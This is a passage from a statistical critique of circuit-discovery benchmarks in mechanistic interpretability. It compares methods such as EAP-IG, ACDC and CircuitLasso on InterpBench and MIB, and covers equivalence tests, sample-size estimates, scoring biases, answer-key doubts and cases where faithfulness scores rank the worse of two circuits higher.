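| 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | +0.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
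| 11 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 19 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.33 | +0.33 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 21 | 8 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 0 |
| 26 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 29 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 33 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 34 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 35 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 36 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 37 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

CircuitLasso and EAP-IG have the same average number of wrong edges on twelve cases, and EAP-IG is ahead on the other four. Yin and colleagues count 11 exact matches because on case 18 the averages agree but the spread across trials differs. Over all 16 cases, CircuitLasso averages 2.35 wrong edges and EAP-IG 2.19. The paper's headline averages of 3.16 and 2.98 also include the IOI model, which has no row in the appendix.

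The exact signed-rank p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, the smallest possible with only four non-zero differences. SciPy's default approximation would give 0.063. The headline averages imply that EAP-IG was also slightly ahead on IOI, by about a third of an edge, and adding that as a fifth difference lowers the exact p-value to 0.0625. None of these p-values is significant at 0.05, but all the differences favor EAP-IG.

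The paired t-test on the 16 rows gives p = 0.072. The mean difference is 0.17 wrong edges, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.35 and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.32. With a margin of half an edge per model, the larger TOST p-value is 0.0008, so the methods count as equivalent. With a margin of a quarter of an edge, the larger p-value is 0.17, so the test does not show equivalence. The smallest margin at which these data support equivalence is 0.32 edges.

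A margin of half an edge is generous for circuits this small. Nine of the 16 have only two edges. A method that always returned an empty circuit would average 3.31 wrong edges, 1.12 more than EAP-IG, so a method could lose almost half of EAP-IG's advantage over an empty circuit and still fall within the margin. On cases 29 and 35, EAP-IG found one of the two edges and CircuitLasso found neither. CircuitLasso found no correct edge on four of the 16 models, compared with one for EAP-IG.

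The total number of errors also hides a trade-off:

| Average per model | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|
| False edges | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Missed edges | 1.65 | 1.90 |

Yin and colleagues argue that false edges are usually the worse problem in practice, which would favour CircuitLasso. But someone who wants as much of the circuit as possible would prefer EAP-IG, which missed fewer edges on five models and more on none (p = 0.0625). The 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.07 to 0.43 edges. These figures come from a second table in the appendix, which implies 3.00 errors for CircuitLasso on case 19 instead of the 3.33 in the first table. Using 3.00 changes the results only slightly, lowering the mean difference in total errors to 0.15 and the smallest supported margin to 0.30.

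### What the ties change

On 11 of the 16 models, the number of wrong edges did not vary between trials for any of the three methods, so more trials would add almost no information. CircuitLasso's extra error on cases 29 and 35 occurred in every trial, so it was not due to chance. EAP-IG is better on those two models, but it is not known how often similar models would appear in a new sample.

The t interval probably makes this look more certain than it is, since it treats the average of twelve zeros and four positive numbers as roughly normal. CircuitLasso lost by a full edge on 2 of 16 models, and at the confidence level of the equivalence test, the true share of such losses could be as high as 34%. If it lost a full edge that often and never won, its average deficit would be at least 0.34, above the supposed limit of 0.32. This calculation still treats the 16 models as independent, although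 several have very similar circuits.

Ties affect the Bayesian signed-rank test differently. With a region of ±0.25 edges, it gives a 0.96 probability that the methods are practically equivalent, 0.04 that EAP-IG is practically better, and 0 that CircuitLasso is, yet TOST could not establish equivalence with the same margin. The methods tie on most models, and the Bayesian test reflects that most common outcome. TOST tests the mean, which also reflects the occasional loss of half a circuit. Someone who needs a method for one important network should care about those losses, so the mean is the better basis for a claim of parity here.

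The near-tie between CircuitLasso and EAP-IG is some evidence that they are close, because this benchmark can reveal differences between methods. Plain EAP made more errors than EAP-IG on nine of the 16 models and fewer on none (p = 0.004), with an average gap of 0.90 edges.

Yin and colleagues also ran a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso, for which the evidence of parity with EAP-IG is stronger. It made one fewer error than EAP-IG on each of cases 13 and 21 and tied on the other 14, and the 90% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.27 to 0.02. But it took 3.7 times as long as the linear version, which makes it slower than EAP-IG on average. The accuracy of the faster, linear version is still in doubt. Yin and colleagues are right to call their comparison descriptive, but the abstract's statement that the accuracy "matches" the best methods is too strong.

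### How many models would a claim of parity need?

For paired scores and two methods that are truly equal, Lakens's formula for 80% power becomes:

$$n = (1.645 + 1.282)^2 \left(\frac{s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 8.6 \left(\frac{s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 allows each one-sided test to fail 10% of the time, since both have to succeed. A true difference of zero is the best case. If one method is slightly worse, its average is already closer to one end of the margin and the study needs more models. The standard deviation of the 16 differences is 0.34 edges, which gives these approximate numbers:

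| Margin, in wrong edges | Models needed if the true difference is 0 | Models needed if it is 0.17, as observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 106 |
| 0.1 | 102 | No number is enough |

A quarter of an edge is a reasonable equivalence margin for these small circuits, because a method that trailed EAP-IG by that much would still keep more than three quarters of EAP-IG's advantage over an empty circuit. If CircuitLasso's true deficit is the observed 0.17 edges, a test on all 86 InterpBench models would have about a 73% chance of establishing equivalence at that margin. The chance would be lower if many of the models count as near-copies of each other.

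For edge AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.055 and no true difference, it takes about 65 models to show that two methods are equal to within 0.02, and about 260 to show that they are equal to within 0.01. Comparing ACDC with EAP-IG on all 86 models could therefore support a claim that they are equal to within 0.02, if they really are that close and the models are different enough to count as independent samples. The researchers would need to commit to that margin before running the methods on the 70 models that were not in the original comparison.

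## Can a significant difference still name the wrong method?

A significance test accounts for chance in the choice of benchmark models, but not for scoring that favors one method. Suppose method B is truly better by 0.01 edge AUROC, but something in the scoring lowers its result by 0.02 on every model, so A appears better by 0.01. Adding models then makes it more likely that the test will name the wrong method. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.055, a paired t-test finds A significantly better about 10% of the time with 16 models, 38% with 86 and almost always with 1,000.

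### Scoring rules that could favour a method

The rule that turns Node SP's components into edges limited it to 0.8 on the eight-edge network worked through at the start. The same rule could also exaggerate the leads over Node SP that Gupta and colleagues found for ACDC, Edge SP and EAP-IG. To check, a researcher could score every method on components instead, giving each component the highest score among its edges. If Node SP's deficit disappeared, the conversion rule would be the cause. Someone who needs to know which edges matter can ignore this problem, since Node SP doesn't distinguish between them.

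Merging each attention head's query, key and value connections could affect the edge-based methods, because an edge into a head has three chances to enter the circuit by mistake, while an edge into an MLP layer has one. If each useless connection has an independent 5% chance of surviving the threshold, an edge into a useless head survives 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). This hurts methods most when their scores for useless connections vary widely, so it could favor either ACDC or EAP-IG in their close comparison, depending on which has the noisier scores. Averaging the three scores before ranking the edges would show whether merging affects the comparison.

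The same comparison also uses KL as the loss for ACDC but cross-entropy for EAP-IG. KL measures the distance from the network's own output, and cross-entropy measures the distance from the correct label. When a network is right and very confident, the two are almost the same, so the bias on these networks may be small. But in the 2023 comparison, replacing KL with each task's own metric put subnetwork probing ahead of ACDC on average. Running ACDC and EAP-IG with both losses would show whether the choice of loss changes which method scores higher.

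### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their fully trained networks could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. EAP-IG also uses gradients, but the small gradients did not seem to hurt its performance.

Edge AUROC depends only on the order of the edges, so small gradients are a problem only when they shrink unevenly across prompts. With cross-entropy, the slope for the correct answer is 1 minus its probability (ignoring the sign). If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9999 on one prompt and 0.99 on another, the slopes are 0.0001 and 0.01. The second prompt can then count 100 times as much in the average, so a few unusual prompts may determine EAP's ranking. EAP-IG also measures the slope closer to the corrupted prompt, where the network no longer gives the original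 answer a probability near 1.

Researchers could test whether this explains ACDC's large lead over EAP by running the methods on copies of each network saved during training. If it does, EAP should be closer to ACDC on the earlier copies. The circuits in those copies would be less reliable, so researchers would also have to measure how much components outside the circuit affect the output.

### Doubts about the answer key

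The strict training swaps activations into components outside the circuit, but such a component may still write the same vector on every input. Swapping then has no effect because it replaces the vector with an identical one. Replacing the activations with zeros removes the vector, which later components may depend on.

Gupta and colleagues tried this on all 16 networks. In eight of them, zeroing at least one outside component changed some of the answers. The worst was case 4, which subtracts the fraction of closing tokens so far from the fraction of opening ones. Zeroing the typical outside component there changed the output 75% of the time. In case 20, a spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own component never changed the answer, but zeroing one of the outside components changed it 10% of the time.

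Replacing one component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect. Replacing all of them at once did more damage, and accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction-of-x task, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original, though 84% stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues say the zeroing results may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but they point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Both zeroing and replacing many components at once can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

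Whether a component with a constant output belongs in the circuit depends partly on how the circuit is defined. The InterpBench key excludes such components, which suits methods that look for differences between inputs, including all five in the published comparison. It also suits the regression method from Yin and colleagues, because a constant can't help predict anything that varies. A method that replaces activations with zeros would find these components and lose points for it. Anyone adding such a method should report results with and without the eight affected networks.

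There is also doubt about the list of edges. Geng and colleagues wanted to run InterpBench's known circuits edge by edge, but InterpBench's evaluator keeps or replaces whole components. Keeping only the listed edges can cut off signals that a component would otherwise send elsewhere. To reproduce the evaluator's results, they had to keep every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit, which turned 30 edges into 587 for task 113 and 10 into 72 for task 25. They left out the IOI model because they could not resolve its conversion.

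The 587 edges include every outgoing connection, whether or not anything depends on it, so they are not a better answer key. But some of the 557 added edges may affect the model's output, and edge AUROC counts them all as wrong. Extra outgoing edges do matter in ordinary language models, where Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's outgoing edges, instead of only those ACDC had selected, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

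Errors in the key don't necessarily change the ranking of the methods. Suppose a share $e$ of the edges listed as non-circuit really belong to the circuit, and each method scores them like any other circuit edge. Comparing one of them with a listed circuit edge is then a coin toss, so

$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1-e)\times\text{true AUROC} + e\times 0.5$$

If $e$ is 10%, a perfect method scores 0.95 and a method that should score 0.90 scores 0.86. The gap shrinks slightly and the order stays the same. The order can change only if some methods find the unlisted edges more often than others. Node SP is the most likely to gain from a broader key, because it keeps every connection between the components it selects. Researchers could patch the disputed edges, first one at a time and then together, and add to the key those that change the model's answer.

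### Does the order carry over to language models?

Mueller and colleagues trained one network with a known IOI circuit, closely following InterpBench's procedure, and ran the same methods on it and on ordinary language models. The table compares edge AUROC on the known circuit with CMD (lower is better) on the IOI task in two language models.

| Method | Edge AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
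|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with learned replacement activations | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned edge mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plain EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching on nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
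| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Methods with a high AUROC tend to have a low CMD on Qwen, but not on GPT-2. Leaving out the random scores, the rank correlation between high AUROC and low CMD is 0.65 for Qwen and −0.03 for GPT-2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. Without exact edge patching, the GPT-2 correlation rises to 0.35. These figures are rough because there are only ten methods and several are close variants of each other.

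Information flow routes, which keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, does as well as the input version of EAP-IG on the known circuit. It does far worse in the language models, and on Qwen it is barely better than random scores.

Exact edge patching performs the swaps that EAP only estimates, and it has the best score in the table on GPT-2. Yet its AUROC of 0.28 on the known circuit is below the random baseline. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for its uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

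Neither reason fully explains a score of 0.28. Fewer examples add noise, which should pull the score towards 0.5. If the circuit had ten edges, a random ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 0.28 would be more than two standard deviations below 0.5. The second reason applies equally to EAP, which also treats each edge separately but scored 0.73. The sign of the effects may have contributed. MIB ranks edges by their signed effects for one of its language-model measures and by the size of the effects for the other. If the AUROC came from signed effects, circuit edges with negative effects would have ranked at the bottom. Recalculating the AUROC from the sizes alone would test this.

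A result on one network is not enough to establish which method is better, however large the gap. With a single paired difference, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a sign test is 1. The result could depend on the IOI task, this simplified circuit or this training run. ACDC also performs exact interventions, and it was among the best methods on InterpBench's 16 networks, so such interventions can work well on networks of this kind. More IOI models with known circuits would help, but training this one took 70 hours on an H100 GPU.

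### When the score prefers a worse circuit

When the correct circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a candidate circuit by its faithfulness to the full network. Geng and colleagues tested whether the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness.

They used ten InterpBench networks, all from the 69 added later, and four language-model tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, acronyms and Python documentation. For each circuit, they measured faithfulness with the KL divergence on 100 prompts, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts. They then counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network on 100 new prompts or, for Greater-Than, how often it gave a valid later year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts. They compared only circuits of equal size, since larger circuits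 tend to preserve more of the behaviour.

Faithfulness misranked circuits even when no discovery method had produced them. Among alternative circuits made by swapping random edges in and out of the known ones, it misranked 4% to 8% of pairs on each language-model task and 1% to 16% on each InterpBench network. With zeros as the replacement, the rate reached 70% on two of the InterpBench networks.

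They then ran four discovery methods with 30 seeds on each of the 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits. The table compares pairs of circuits that the same method found for the same task. For misranked pairs, the loss is how many percentage points lower the preferred circuit's accuracy was than the other circuit's.

| Method | Misranked, language models | Average loss | Misranked, InterpBench | Average loss |
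|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

Most of these losses are small enough to be noise. If two circuits disagree on three prompts out of 100, the standard error of their difference is about 1.7 points, so even a perfect score would appear to misrank some pairs. Geng and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a paired bootstrap over the prompts, which accounts for chance in the sampling of prompts but not in the choice of tasks. The 435 pairs also overlap because they are formed from 30 circuits, and the researchers present their rates as descriptions of these particular circuits.

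Some misrankings were serious. Counting all three kinds of replacement (other prompts, averages and zeros), there were 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks. In 144 of them, just under 1%, KL and two other faithfulness scores all ranked a circuit above one that was at least five points better.

### Is the better-behaved circuit the right one?

The behavioural test also has limits, because a circuit can give the right answers without using the network's real mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, the circuits found by EAP-IG matched the network's answers more often on average than the known circuit did on nine of the ten InterpBench networks, so the test scored them above the correct circuit. On the tenth network, both matched every time.

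The test also compares only the top answers. Suppose the full network gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.0008 for the first circuit and 1.57 for the second, so the first has a much better faithfulness score. The second does better on the behavioural test because its top answer matches the full network's. Geng and colleagues would count this pair as misranked, but many people would agree with the faithfulness score.

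They attribute misranking to the replaced activations, which force the circuit to run on inputs it would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 cases, they found a combination that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit looks better. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoring signals can also reverse a correct ranking.

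Edge AUROC avoids this problem in the final score because it compares edges with the known circuit instead of measuring faithfulness. But ACDC and subnetwork probing still use faithfulness to search for a circuit, and most comparisons on language models use it to decide which method is better. Geng and colleagues also found more misranking on the language-model tasks (18.0% of pairs across all methods) than on InterpBench (8.7%), so faithfulness was less reliable where there was no known circuit.

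Their results also show how much the winner can depend on the score. On answers matched, EAP-IG's circuits beat ACDC's on all ten InterpBench networks, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.002. On edge AUROC, Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods, and ACDC was slightly ahead. The studies used different networks, and the later one limited each run to 30 minutes and made ACDC return circuits of a fixed size, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the p-value could conclude that EAP-IG is better at finding the true circuit, although the behavioural test does not measure that.

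### Known circuits as a minimum check

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each runs only one algorithm, so the results may not carry over to larger models. They still defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that if a method can't find the circuit in a small network built to contain one, it won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model.

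They have some evidence that the networks are realistic. They ran ACDC at various thresholds, removed the components it rejected and recorded how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the average correlation with normally trained networks was 0.80 for networks trained by their method and 0.57 for compiled ones. This supports applying ACDC results to other small networks that do the same tasks, but it provides little evidence about EAP and even less about a language model with billions of parameters.

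The argument for a minimum check also assumes that the benchmark is easier than a real network in every way that matters. Having one small circuit and a single task makes it easier, but its very small gradients may make it harder for EAP than an ordinary network. On the IOI task in MIB, the circuits plain EAP found matched the full GPT-2 model as closely as those found by either version of EAP-IG. Exact edge patching failed the check badly but did best on GPT-2, so a rule that rejected every method with a poor score on known circuits would have rejected it.

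A poor score is still a useful warning, and anyone who wants to use the method anyway should have a testable explanation for the score. If small gradients cause EAP's low scores, EAP should improve on networks whose training stopped earlier. If it doesn't, the case for using it on larger models weakens. A good score is weaker evidence than a poor one, since information flow routes scored well on the known circuit but then did poorly in both language models.
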